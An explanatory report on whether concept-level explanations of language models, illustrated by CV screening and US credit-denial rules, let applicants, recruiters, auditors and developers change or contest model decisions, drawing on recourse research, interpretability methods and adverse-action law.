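# Do Concept-Level Explanations Let Overseers Change or Contest What a Language Model Does?

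## What recourse, concepts and overseers mean here

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to get a different outcome from an automated decision by changing something they are able to change. Much of the research concerns credit, where a model takes in a list of numbers such as income and debt. Language models take in text, and researchers often explain their outputs in terms of concepts, which are properties a reader can recognise in a passage, such as seniority or urgency. These concept-level explanations can be true without enabling their readers to change or challenge the output.

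Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen CVs, and the model rejects an applicant with a one-line explanation, "limited leadership experience". The applicant can treat this as advice, spend a year running a team and apply again. If she has already run a team but her CV lists the work under a vague job title, rewriting two lines may be enough. If the CV plainly says that she managed eight people, she can object and ask somebody to look again.

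The recruiter who uses the tool can overrule it for this applicant, or edit its instructions so that coordinating volunteers counts as leadership. An outside auditor cannot give anyone an interview, but can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in leadership and check whether the decision changes. The auditor can then do the same with age or a career break, in case "leadership" is a proxy for something the employer may not use. The developer can strengthen or weaken whatever internal signal is associated with leadership, or revisit the training examples from which the model learned what a leader is. All four are overseers in the broad sense that they try to correct or challenge what a model does.

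### Recourse as the cheapest change that works

The basic form of explanation in this research comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A counterfactual explanation describes how a case would have to differ for the outcome to differ. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Producing such an explanation doesn't require looking inside the model. Wachter and colleagues had the smallest such difference in mind, though they allowed that several different ones may help more. The difference doesn't have to be one the person can bring about, so an explanation could say that a job applicant would have succeeded if they were three years younger.

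The missing restriction came from Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They write the search for recourse as an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x), such that f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the list of features that describes a person to the model, such as income, debt and number of credit cards. The action a lists a change for each feature, with a zero wherever nothing changes, so x + a describes the same person after acting. The function f is the model, which stays fixed, and its output is +1 for the wanted outcome and −1 for a refusal. The action set A(x) contains all the changes this person can make given their current features. The cost is a number for how hard an action is. It is zero for doing nothing and never lower for a larger change. Recourse is the lowest-cost action in A(x) that turns the refusal into an approval.

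This definition of recourse depends mostly on the action set A(x), the set of changes a person can make. A feature is immutable if the action set allows no change to it, and conditionally immutable if that holds only from some starting points. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one. If an exhaustive search finds no action that works, this proves that the model gives the person no recourse for as long as it stays in use. Ustun and colleagues point out that ordinary explanation methods cannot prove this, because they may miss a change that would work. The proof is only as reliable as the action set. If the bounds are too tight, people who have recourse will be classed as having none, and if they are too loose, a model will be credited with giving recourse even when someone would have to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million.

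Later papers have complicated almost every symbol. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) separates the features that nobody can change from those that a particular person cannot change, and lets each person weight the difficulty of changing the rest. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) argues that cost is subjective and that actions take time to have their effects. Both also model the causal links between features, since a higher salary tends to increase savings. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) adds that the request must stay fixed. A student who fails to get one grant and applies for another has made a different request, which is not recourse.

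With a language model, x is a text and a is an edit to it, so the plus sign no longer means literal addition. Ustun and colleagues solve their problem for linear models with a short list of features. No comparable procedure searches every possible edit of a CV, so here the formula defines recourse but can seldom be used to calculate it. The applicant may satisfy it either by changing the facts and updating the CV to match, or by leaving the facts alone and changing the wording. Inventing a year of management experience would also satisfy f(x + a) = +1, and only the action set rules it out.

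### Changing an outcome and contesting it

The applicant who points to the eight people she managed is contesting the outcome, which means challenging it as wrong or unjustified and asking for a review without first changing herself or her CV. Wachter and colleagues listed understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future ones as separate aims of an explanation.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which concerns a future decision, from contesting, which concerns a past one. They also use the example of CV screening, with an applicant who learns that one additional internship would have brought an interview. This helps with the next application but doesn't show whether this rejection was fair. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish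 the two by what the person presumes about the original decision. A borrower who seeks recourse accepts that the bank judged correctly and tries to become someone who would repay, while a borrower who contests the refusal maintains that they would have repaid all along.

The two uses tend to call for different information. Race, gender and age are strong grounds for a complaint when they should have played no part in a decision, but a person cannot readily change them. Huang and Grote conclude that we cannot expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes. Their generalisation holds less well in the CV case, where the applicant could gain more leadership experience or dispute the claim that hers is limited. She can do either because her complaint would be that the fact is wrong, rather than that using it is forbidden. Wachter and colleagues describe the same kind of situation when they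 suggest that an applicant who is told she was refused for low income can check the income figure.

Recourse also assumes that the parties cooperate and that the applicant takes the advice in good faith, whereas contesting a decision is adversarial, and the institution may prefer to keep its errors hidden. Huang and Grote therefore ask only that useful information show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Overturning the decision takes more than that, and whether anyone is legally required to hold the review is a separate question.

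### Three kinds of concept-level explanation

Three different procedures could have produced the line about leadership, but all of them explain the model's behavior in terms of concepts. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes CV screening, contrasts concept-based explanations with token-level ones, which score the word pieces of the input. If a token-level heat map highlights "team" and "led", the reader still has to work out what the words mean together.

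One procedure measures a concept's effect by editing the input text, without looking inside the model. Someone rewrites a CV as it would read if the applicant had more leadership experience, runs the model on both versions and subtracts. If x is the original CV and x′ is the new version, f(x′) − f(x) is the effect of the concept for this applicant, and the average over many CVs is its effect for the model in general. Producing a fair x′ is hard because gaining one kind of experience usually changes other things about an applicant too. Toker and colleagues therefore specify in advance which concepts influence which, and carry a change in one through to the others before a language model writes the new text.

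A concept can also come from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as it computes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a concept as a pair: a variable that the model computes with, and a description that a human can read. Researchers obtain such pairs in several ways:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from the activations whether, say, a text expresses leadership.
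- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary. Many of the features match something recognisable, and people or other models then name them.
- A concept bottleneck model has a layer of named concepts built into it. The computation passes through that layer, so anyone with access can read a value there and overwrite it.

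Researchers apply probes and autoencoders after a model has been trained, and information can be present in the model's activations without affecting its output. Madsen and colleagues note that a probe can detect a property with perfect accuracy even if the model ignores it. For this reason, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, measure a concept's impact by how much the prediction changes when they remove the concept. They compare a concept without impact to ice cream sales, which rise with sunburn but do not cause it.

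Someone can also find a concept but have little influence over the model through it. The usual method is steering, which adds a scaled vector to the activations while the model runs: h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation at some layer, v is the concept's direction and α is the steering strength. Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* that finding v does not guarantee that steering along it will change the output as intended.

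A bottleneck removes the doubt about whether a model uses a concept, because the model is designed to use it. Madsen and colleagues, who build such models, argue for them on this ground. But the labels can still mislead. They also describe leakage, where a variable labeled "sports" carries information about gender as well. A "leadership" variable could do the same, and an auditor who trusted the label would miss it.

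The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model. It can give a reason after the decision or in a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes an answer. Ordinary training does not tie this text to the computation behind the decision, so the reason may sound right but misdescribe how the model decided. Even a true reason may leave out something the person needs to know. Arunkumar V has language models explain the decisions of separate rule systems, where a reason can be checked exactly. If two rules each bar an applicant, an explanation that cites only one is correct, but an applicant who acts on it will be refused again.

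### Who can change what

Five things can be changed in the CV case: the facts about the applicant, the wording of the CV, the prompt (the instructions the model receives with the CV), the activations and the training data. Who can change each one varies, and the table gives typical arrangements.

| Overseer | Facts | Wording | Prompt | Activations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant (affected person) | Yes, often slowly | Yes | No | No | No |
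| Recruiter (user) | Only errors in the record | No | Often | No | No |
| Employer (deployer) | Only errors in the record | No | Yes | Only if it runs the model itself | Sometimes, through further training |
| Outside auditor | In test CVs | In test CVs | In test runs, with permission | Only with access to the model's weights | No |
| Developer | No | No | Default instructions | Yes | Yes |

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) sort the audiences for interpretability research along similar lines. Developers curate data and alter behaviour, end users decide whether to trust or override an output, and auditors enforce compliance. They also observe that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which the owners of proprietary models usually withhold. Explanations from a model's internals are therefore directly useful mainly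 to developers, and to others only if someone gives them access to the model, while the applicant receives only a sentence of explanation.

Overseers need more than access. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do, and causal power as the ability to influence the system's processes and outputs. An explanation can supply some of that knowledge but doesn't give the overseer causal power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds practical limits, including authority, skill, effort and the consequences of delay. For example, a recruiter with every permission needed to edit the prompt may never do it if they have three hundred CVs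 to clear by Friday.

### Five questions to put to a result

In recourse research, Budde and colleagues ask that a recommendation be valid and feasible, require little effort, and lead to a plausible profile, one that a real person might have. These criteria suit a person who faces a fixed model, but they fit less well when the overseer is a developer who changes the model. For such changes, Orgad and colleagues propose specificity, meaning that unrelated behaviour stays the same, and generalisation beyond the original setting. The five questions below combine the two sets of criteria, though the grouping and wording are new here.

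1. Does the named concept move the output? If it does, the explanation is faithful. If the model would have rejected the CV whatever it contained about leadership, the rest hardly matters.
2. Can this overseer change it? The concept has to be actionable for the person concerned, and the change feasible within real limits of time, money and permission. The answer may be yes for the developer and no for the applicant.
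3. Does the change reach the wanted outcome? A concept can shift a score and leave it short of the threshold, or a second reason for refusal may stand behind the one in the explanation. A recommendation that succeeds is valid.
4. Does it leave correct behaviour intact? A developer who weakens the model's response to leadership may find that it now passes people who cannot do the job.
5. Does it keep working? A robust change survives small differences in the input, in how someone carries it out, and in the model. Wachter and colleagues saw the difficulty early, and suggested that a decision-maker could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period.

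An explanation used to contest a decision has to meet different criteria. Whether the named concept affected the output still matters a great deal when the complaint is about an improper reason. But the person doesn't need to be able to change that concept, since people can object that their age decided the matter even though they can't change their age. The evidence has to be good enough to make someone reopen the case, rather than help the person reach the outcome they want. An explanation that gives the applicant nothing to do may therefore still be what the auditor needs.

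## What can be proved about explanations and recourse

In a few cases, researchers have proved that qualities people want from an explanation are incompatible. Most of the proofs concern models that take in a short list of numbers, and some results carry over better than others to text explained in terms of concepts.

### Similar applicants can need opposite advice

An attribution method, such as LIME or SHAP, gives each feature of a case a weight for how much it affects the output and in which direction. For the weights to help with recourse, someone who changes their features in the direction of the weights should be able to get the outcome they want. The weights should also vary continuously, so that people with nearly the same features get nearly the same explanation. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves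 that no single attribution method can meet both requirements for every model.

The recourse requirement is lenient. Let φ(x) be the attribution for a person at x who can move at most a distance δ. If any points within that distance give the wanted outcome, φ(x) must point towards one of them, but it doesn't matter which one or how long φ(x) is. If there are no such points, φ(x) can be anything.

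The conflict can arise even with a single feature, x. Suppose a firm interviews clear specialists, who have negative values of x, and clear generalists, who have positive values, and rejects everyone in between. The model approves anyone with |x| ≥ 1, and a person can change their x by at most 1.

- For x between −1 and 0, the point −1 is within reach and +1 is not, so φ(x) must be negative.
- For x between 0 and 1, only +1 is within reach, so φ(x) must be positive.
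- At x = 0 both points are exactly 1 away. Recourse exists, so φ(0) cannot be zero.

If φ is negative just to the left of 0 and positive just to the right, it can be continuous at 0 only if φ(0) = 0, which the last condition rules out. Applicants at −0.01 and 0.01 have almost the same profile, yet one has to specialise and the other has to broaden.

The conflict depends on how far people can move. If the limit were 0.8, nobody between −0.2 and 0.2 would have any recourse, and the attribution could pass through zero there without misleading anyone. The general theorem is that for any limit δ, and under mild conditions on what the person wants, some continuous model produces the conflict. Counterfactual explanations provide recourse but are not continuous. The theorem covers them too, because the difference between the counterfactual and the original case is itself an attribution.

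Even ordinary models can cause problems. Fokkema and colleagues use a photo checker, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a Dutch railway card, that accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. One rejected picture would have been accepted with a darker background, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based methods they tried each produced a flat map that did not show this.

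Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways around the theorem. One is to use a simple model whose approved cases form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The nearest approved point is then always unique and moves smoothly with x. Another is to accept the jumps because exact ties are rare, although many people may be close to a tie. A third is to give several attributions at once, much as Wachter and colleagues suggested for counterfactuals, so that the applicant at 0 learns that both directions work.

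The option closest to a concept-level explanation is to describe the model in more abstract features. In the example, the advice could be to increase x², or in words, to have a more distinctive profile. That advice is the same on both sides of 0, but only because it leaves out whether to increase or decrease x.

The theorem does not formally apply to text, because its proof needs a continuous range of possible inputs and CVs differ by whole words. It does apply to a concept with a continuous score, provided that people can reach all the values in between. Text still has a discrete version of the problem, because in a series of CVs that goes from specialist to generalist in small steps, the right advice has to switch somewhere between two neighbours. So if an auditor finds that two similar applicants received opposite advice, that alone is not evidence that the explanations are arbitrary.

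### Changing one feature changes others

Even a stable explanation can recommend the wrong action if it treats features as independent. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give an example in *Algorithmic Recourse* of someone with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The model approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, so this applicant is $25,000 short. One of the nearest counterfactuals has a salary of $100,000 and the same balance. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which the model multiplies by five, so the applicant reaches the threshold with a raise $15,000 smaller than the counterfactual recommended.

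Causal recourse includes such side effects in the search. It starts from equations for how each feature depends on the others and on the person's own circumstances. Here the balance is 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects this person's savings, and the current figures give U = $2,500. Keeping U fixed and setting the salary to $85,000 gives a balance of $28,000. The method looks for the easiest action that leads to approval after the features are recomputed, instead of the nearest approved set of features.

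Karimi and colleagues also proved that the simpler approach, changing exactly the features that differ in the counterfactual, is certain to produce that counterfactual only if no other feature depends on them. Otherwise, changes in the dependent features can cancel the benefit. For example, if a farmer moves a rice paddy uphill because the counterfactual has a higher elevation, the paddy will also be colder, and the predicted yield may not change.

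The same reasoning applies to text, but the calculation is seldom possible. An applicant who takes a management job gains leadership experience and may lose recent technical work, and both changes will show on her CV. Even rewording the CV has side effects, because a sentence about leadership also affects the length and tone. Calculating recourse would require equations for how all these concepts depend on one another. Such equations could be written for the LIBERTy benchmark because its cases were constructed, but an employer with real applicants does not have them.

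### Gaming the model and improving

An applicant can also win approval without becoming better qualified. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of an action with two matrices of causal strengths, G_x and G_y. An action a changes a person's features by Δx = G_xᵀa and their true outcome, such as their ability to repay, by Δy = G_yᵀa. Opening dummy credit card accounts can raise a credit score through Δx while Δy stays at zero. This is gaming, whereas an action that also raises the true outcome is an improvement.

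The distinction matters once the lender retrains on people who followed the advice. The new model leads to new advice, which changes the next round of applicants. Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable point, where retraining returns the same model, and prove that repeated retraining gets close to one if people respond weakly enough. With constants estimated from their data, the guarantee holds only for a response strength below roughly 10⁻⁸. But in their experiments, full retraining settled at every strength they tried on Taiwanese credit records, and it failed only at strengths of 5 and above on a partly synthetic loan dataset. They also assume a linear model and a known causal graph.

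In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ask which advice still works after this kind of retraining. In their example, a firm screens software engineers partly on their GitHub activity, a public record of code contributions. A master's degree is a cause of skill, while GitHub activity is an effect of it, and applicants can use tools to generate daily contributions automatically. If many applicants inflate their activity, it stops predicting skill, and the retrained model may reject those who followed the advice to increase it.

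In a simulation based on college admission data, the acceptance rate among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after retraining. It did not fall when the advice was limited to causes of the true outcome. König and colleagues had designed the simulation so that changing an effect of the outcome was more attractive than changing a cause, so the size of the drop illustrates the danger but doesn't estimate how common it is. They also construct a case in which advice about causes fails because people with low unobserved ability are the ones advised to get a degree. Once these people make up a fifth of the training data, the new model rejects everyone with their combination of degree and GitHub activity.

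This result applies quite directly to text, because the wording of a CV is an effect of what the applicant has done. If enough people learn to write that they led a team of eight, the phrase loses its value as evidence. But the usual definition of gaming, a change in the prediction without a change in the true outcome, is too broad here. It covers an applicant who really managed eight people and replaces a vague job title with that fact, even though her new CV gives the employer better evidence.

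### What happens when the model changes

Models also change for reasons that have nothing to do with recourse. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained models on one set of data, generated advice, retrained the models on data that was newer, corrected or from another place, and counted how much of the advice no longer worked. The share ranged from 0% to 100%. When they retrained bail models on data from 1980 after first using data from 1978, more than 96% of the advice failed for logistic regression but less than 1% failed for gradient-boosted trees. Causal recourse was not reliable either, since 96% of it failed for one model of German credit risk.

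Recourse can fail when a model changes, mainly because the change that takes the least effort moves a person only just past the decision boundary. Rawal and colleagues prove that, if the boundary shifts at random by a small amount, the recommendation that takes less effort is on average at least as likely to fail as one that takes more. For a linear model and a parallel shift of size m, they derive a failure probability of 1 − e^(−ρm), where a larger ρ means that the recommendations lie closer to the boundary. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as the action that takes the least effort, which is therefore also the action most likely to fail after such a shift.

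Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, respond by planning for the worst plausible update. Their method, ROAR, chooses the new features x″ by solving

min over x″ ∈ A of max over δ ∈ Δ of [ ℓ(f with weights w + δ, at x″) + λ · cost(x, x″) ]

Here A contains the permitted results, w is the model's current weights, and Δ is the set of small changes to those weights that the method guards against. The loss ℓ is high when the changed model would refuse the person, and λ sets how much the cost counts. When Upadhyay and colleagues retrained a logistic regression on shifted data about Californian small-business loans, 31% of ordinary counterfactuals still worked, compared with 98% of those from ROAR. On corrected German credit data, ROAR raised the share from 54% to 94% but tripled the average cost.

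Robust advice of this kind still assumes that approval depends only on the applicant's own score, but employers usually have a limited number of interviews. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, simulate a competition in which a fixed number of the best applicants succeed in each round. The standard advice is to reach the previous round's threshold, but only about 40% of those who did so and reapplied were accepted, because others had improved and new candidates had arrived. Their system learns by trial and error to set a suitable target score. Its advice is more reliable, but the targets are harder to reach, and the longer the advice has to stay valid, the fewer people follow it in time.

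None of these experiments used a language model, so they don't show how often advice about a CV would fail. The guarantees also transfer poorly to language models. ROAR protects against small changes to known weights, but a provider may replace a language model with one trained from scratch, and neither the applicant nor the employer can know in advance how much the two will differ. An employer who edits the prompt also changes the decision rule, even if the weights stay the same. The point about margins probably still applies, because a CV edited just enough to pass could fail after a small change to the model or prompt.

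An employer that wants its advice to last could keep the model and prompt fixed for a stated period, or retest the advice after each update and warn people when it no longer works. When someone contests a past rejection, an accurate explanation is still true of the model that made the decision, but an auditor can check it only if somebody has kept that version and its prompt. Developers face a similar problem, because a steering vector is derived from one set of weights and may not work with the next.

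### What short explanations take for granted

Stability is one of four assumptions identified in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). The paper considers counterfactuals together with principal reasons, the main factors that US credit law requires lenders to disclose when they refuse someone credit. Both kinds of explanation pick out a few features and leave out the rest. The table lists the assumptions with examples from credit, and the last column applies them to CV screening.

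| Assumption | How it can fail in credit | How it can fail with a CV |
|---|---|---|
| A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action | A better-paid job raises income but resets length of employment | "More leadership" could mean a new job, a volunteer role or a rewritten paragraph |
| The training data show how to compare changes in different features | One lender's data may equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income, another's with $10,000 | Leadership and technical depth have no common unit |
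| Other parts of the person's life don't matter | Staying in a job to lengthen employment may mean giving up better health insurance | Wording that suits one employer's model may do worse with another's |
| The model is stable, moving in the recommended direction always helps, and there are only two outcomes | Two to four years in a job may help while five or more hurt, and loans come at different interest rates | Too much seniority may make an applicant look overqualified, and the output may be a ranking |

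The assumptions are all at least as doubtful for text as for credit. The first two are more doubtful for text, because "leadership" lacks the fixed meaning of a number such as income.

What an explanation leaves out also affects whether people can contest the decision. Counterfactual methods look for features that are easy to change. Barocas and colleagues warn that these methods may therefore conceal that a decision depended largely on race and lead the applicant to think the result was within their control.

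Recourse can also fail because an explanation leaves something out. A borrower who is told only to raise her income and reduce her debt may change jobs to earn more, without knowing that her length of employment also affects the decision. The lender could have warned her, since length of employment is a named feature in its model.

### Information that bypasses the named concepts

With a language model, the missing factor may not have a name. Suppose a model's decision comes from two named concepts and a hidden remainder, which stands for everything else in its activations that affects the result:

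score = 2 × experience + 1 × writing + 3 × remainder

The model accepts anyone who scores at least 3.

| Case | Experience | Writing | Remainder | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CV | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rejected |
| Developer overwrites experience inside the model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Accepted |
| Applicant rewrites the CV to show experience | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Rejected |

The developer changes only one number, but the applicant has to change the text, and her new paragraph might displace a project description that the model had responded to even though no named concept covered it. The explanation correctly gives experience a weight of 2, but an extra unit of experience raises her score by only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the remainder keeps falling at the same rate, she needs four units to be accepted. If it fell by more than two-thirds for each unit, adding experience would lower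 her score.

A closely related problem is leakage in concept bottleneck models, as with the "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. Leaked information is inside the named concepts rather than in a separate remainder, but the outputs can be identical. Suppose the model has no remainder, and its "experience" variable equals real experience plus 1.5 times the same hidden information. Twice this variable plus the writing score gives the same total as before for every CV. Overwriting the variable with 1 still leads to acceptance, and the rewritten CV still scores 1.5.

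The concept values differ between the two versions. With leakage, the rewritten CV gets 0.25 for experience, so a reader could at least ask why a full unit counted for so little. With a hidden remainder, it gets 1, and none of the named concepts explains the rejection. A bottleneck that sends everything through named variables prevents information from bypassing them but still allows leakage.

The example applies directly to text, but it proves only that such a gap is possible. Measuring the gap in a real model takes experiments. An overseer with access to the activations can overwrite a concept, separately edit the text to change the same concept, and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ and the other named concepts have stayed the same, the text edit has changed something that the explanation leaves out. The applicant needs the result of the text edit, because that is the change she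 can make. The difference between the two results gives an auditor reason to investigate further, since the hidden information could include age or a career break.

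## What reasons for credit denials let applicants change

For more than half a century, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. They send letters, called adverse-action notices, that each list a few factors. Because credit models use short lists of numbers as input, researchers can calculate whether changing a listed factor would have led to approval.

### What a lender has to disclose

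Lenders' duty to explain credit denials comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rules that implement it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses a completed consumer application normally has 30 days to notify the applicant in writing. The notice must either give the reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones for the denial. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

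Under the Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", because the applicant might find it odd. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The customary limit of four reasons also comes from the commentary, which sets no maximum but describes more than four as "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

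Lenders usually express the reasons in standard phrases, or reason codes. The sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a checklist of 23 phrases, such as "limited credit experience" and "bankruptcy", with a space for other reasons. If none of these is accurate, the lender has to write one that is. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be too broad.

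The Bureau used to publish guidance on how these requirements apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders owe the same notice even if they don't understand their own model. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with vague reasons. If a lender's algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. Nor would "purchasing history" if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the shops they use.

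The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*). They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) adds that the decision was not necessarily final. The duty to give reasons did not depend on the circulars, which had never imposed legal requirements of their own. Consumer lawyers can still draw on withdrawn guidance in court, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025).

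The Bureau then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective 21 July. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs as the subjects of the amendments. It does not list adverse-action notices, and the commentary on the Bureau's website in August 2026 still included the requirements described above. A lender with a complex model must therefore still give each refused applicant specific and accurate reasons, although it no longer has the Bureau's examples to follow.

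### Discrimination, errors and recourse

Circular 2023-03 gave three purposes for the notices: to prevent and identify discrimination, to let people correct lenders' mistakes, and to help them improve their credit. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) distinguishes the same three. The first two are ways to contest a decision, and only the third is recourse.

To correct an error, an applicant has to find it. Suppose the denial notice lists "collection action or judgment". If the lender relied on a credit report, the applicant can request a free copy within 60 days, discover that the debt belongs to someone with a similar name, and dispute the entry with the agency that compiled the report. The reason only has to be specific enough to lead the applicant to the right entry, whether or not they could have changed anything about the debt.

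Discrimination is harder to detect from a notice. A lender is unlikely to list race as a reason, and a neutral factor such as length of residence might disadvantage one group without a single letter showing it. Until 2026, Regulation B recognised claims based on such effects. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the April amendments removed this ground, although lenders still may not use a neutral factor as an intentional proxy. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may also still allow claims based on effects. Under ECOA, the applicant now needs evidence of intent, and the notice provides little because the lender doesn't have to explain why it uses a factor.

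Comparing the reasons given to many applicants could reveal more. But in May 2026 the Bureau also dropped denial reasons from the data lenders must report about small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*.

The law doesn't require lenders to give reasons that applicants can act on. A notice can comply fully by listing a bankruptcy that the applicant can do nothing about, and it should list the bankruptcy if that was a principal reason for the denial.

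### From scores to reason codes

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a points-based credit score. For each factor, the lender can compare the applicant's points with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The lender then lists the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

Suppose a lender requires 100 points and an applicant has 88: 5 for length of residence, 15 for recent credit inquiries and 68 for everything else. Applicants who only just passed average 20, 23 and 58 on these factors. This applicant is 15 points below that average on residence and 8 below on inquiries, so residence is the first reason for the denial. If each further year at the same address adds two points, the applicant will need six years to gain the missing 12. But if a few months without new credit applications would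 raise the points for inquiries from 15 to 30, the applicant could pass much sooner that way, even though residence contributed more to the denial.

Lenders with more complex models often use SHAP or LIME instead, according to Cheon and colleagues. They rank the features by their weights and convert the top few into reason codes. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, often the average, among the features. For a simple points-based score, this gives the same shortfalls as the commentary's method. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for cases similar to the applicant's and uses that model's weights. Both methods measure how much a feature contributed to the result, which is a reasonable reading of "principal reason", but not what would happen if this applicant changed the feature.

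### The share of changes that would work

Cheon and colleagues propose a measure for this purpose, the responsiveness score. For a person with features x, the score of feature j is

μ_j(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval, given a ∈ A_j(x) )

Here f is the model, and A_j(x) contains the actions in the action set that change feature j, along with any changes they cause in other features. The score is the probability that the model approves after an action picked at random from A_j(x). When the feature has a limited number of possible values, this is the share of reachable values at which the model approves.

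In the paper's example, the model denies credit to a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The applicant can reduce the number of loans to two, one or zero. The model approves the application with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible changes lead to approval, so the responsiveness score for the number of loans is 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor feature is finding a guarantor, which leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age can't be changed in this example, so it scores 0.

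The score of 2/3 is not this applicant's chance of success, because paying off one loan guarantees approval and paying off two guarantees refusal. The score also depends on which values count as reachable. Cheon and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the true responsiveness, because real people face limits that the calculation omits. This holds for whether any change works, but not for the share of reachable changes that work. If the applicant can afford to pay off only one loan, having two loans left is the only reachable value and the score rises to 1.

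A score of 0 for every feature can mean either that nothing would change the decision or that the applicant has to change several features together.

### How often the listed reasons would have worked

Cheon and colleagues applied the measure to three public datasets: home-equity credit applications from the scoring company FICO (5,842 people after cleaning), a German credit dataset (1,000) and the Give Me Some Credit dataset (120,268). They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model (a kind of boosted decision tree) on each. For each applicant denied by a model, they listed up to four features with the highest LIME or SHAP weights. They also converted numerical features into categories, such as whether someone uses at least half of their available credit, so they could check every feasible action. They limited these actions only in ways that nobody could dispute,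 such as not letting applicants erase a past late payment.

With logistic regression on the FICO data, 41.0% of the people refused could have succeeded by changing one feature. Another 36.8% had to change several at once, and 22.2% had no recourse. The share without recourse depended heavily on the model. XGBoost left 53.1% without recourse on the same data, while the random forest left only 0.2% without it on Give Me Some Credit. A better explanation can't help people who have no recourse, but a lender could check how many applicants a model would leave in that position before choosing it.

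For the same logistic regression, 92.7% of the LIME explanations and 77.3% of the SHAP explanations contained no responsive feature, meaning no feature that could get the applicant approved if they changed it alone. These figures include the 59% of people who had no such feature. The table separates them from the people who had at least one, and its third row is calculated from the published percentages.

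| People refused by logistic regression, FICO data | LIME | LIME without immutable features | SHAP | SHAP without immutable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change would work | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Only a joint change would work | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| One feature would be enough, but the list omits every such feature | 33.7% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 11.3% |
| The list includes at least one feature that would be enough | 7.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 29.7% |

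Among the people who could have succeeded by changing one feature, SHAP listed at least one suitable feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. SHAP's ranking is therefore poor for this purpose, but the headline figure of 77.3% overstates the problem. For people who needed to change several features together, the measure would have counted every listed feature as unresponsive even if the list contained exactly the right combination. But an applicant who receives four reasons can't tell from the notice whether they need to change only one or all four.

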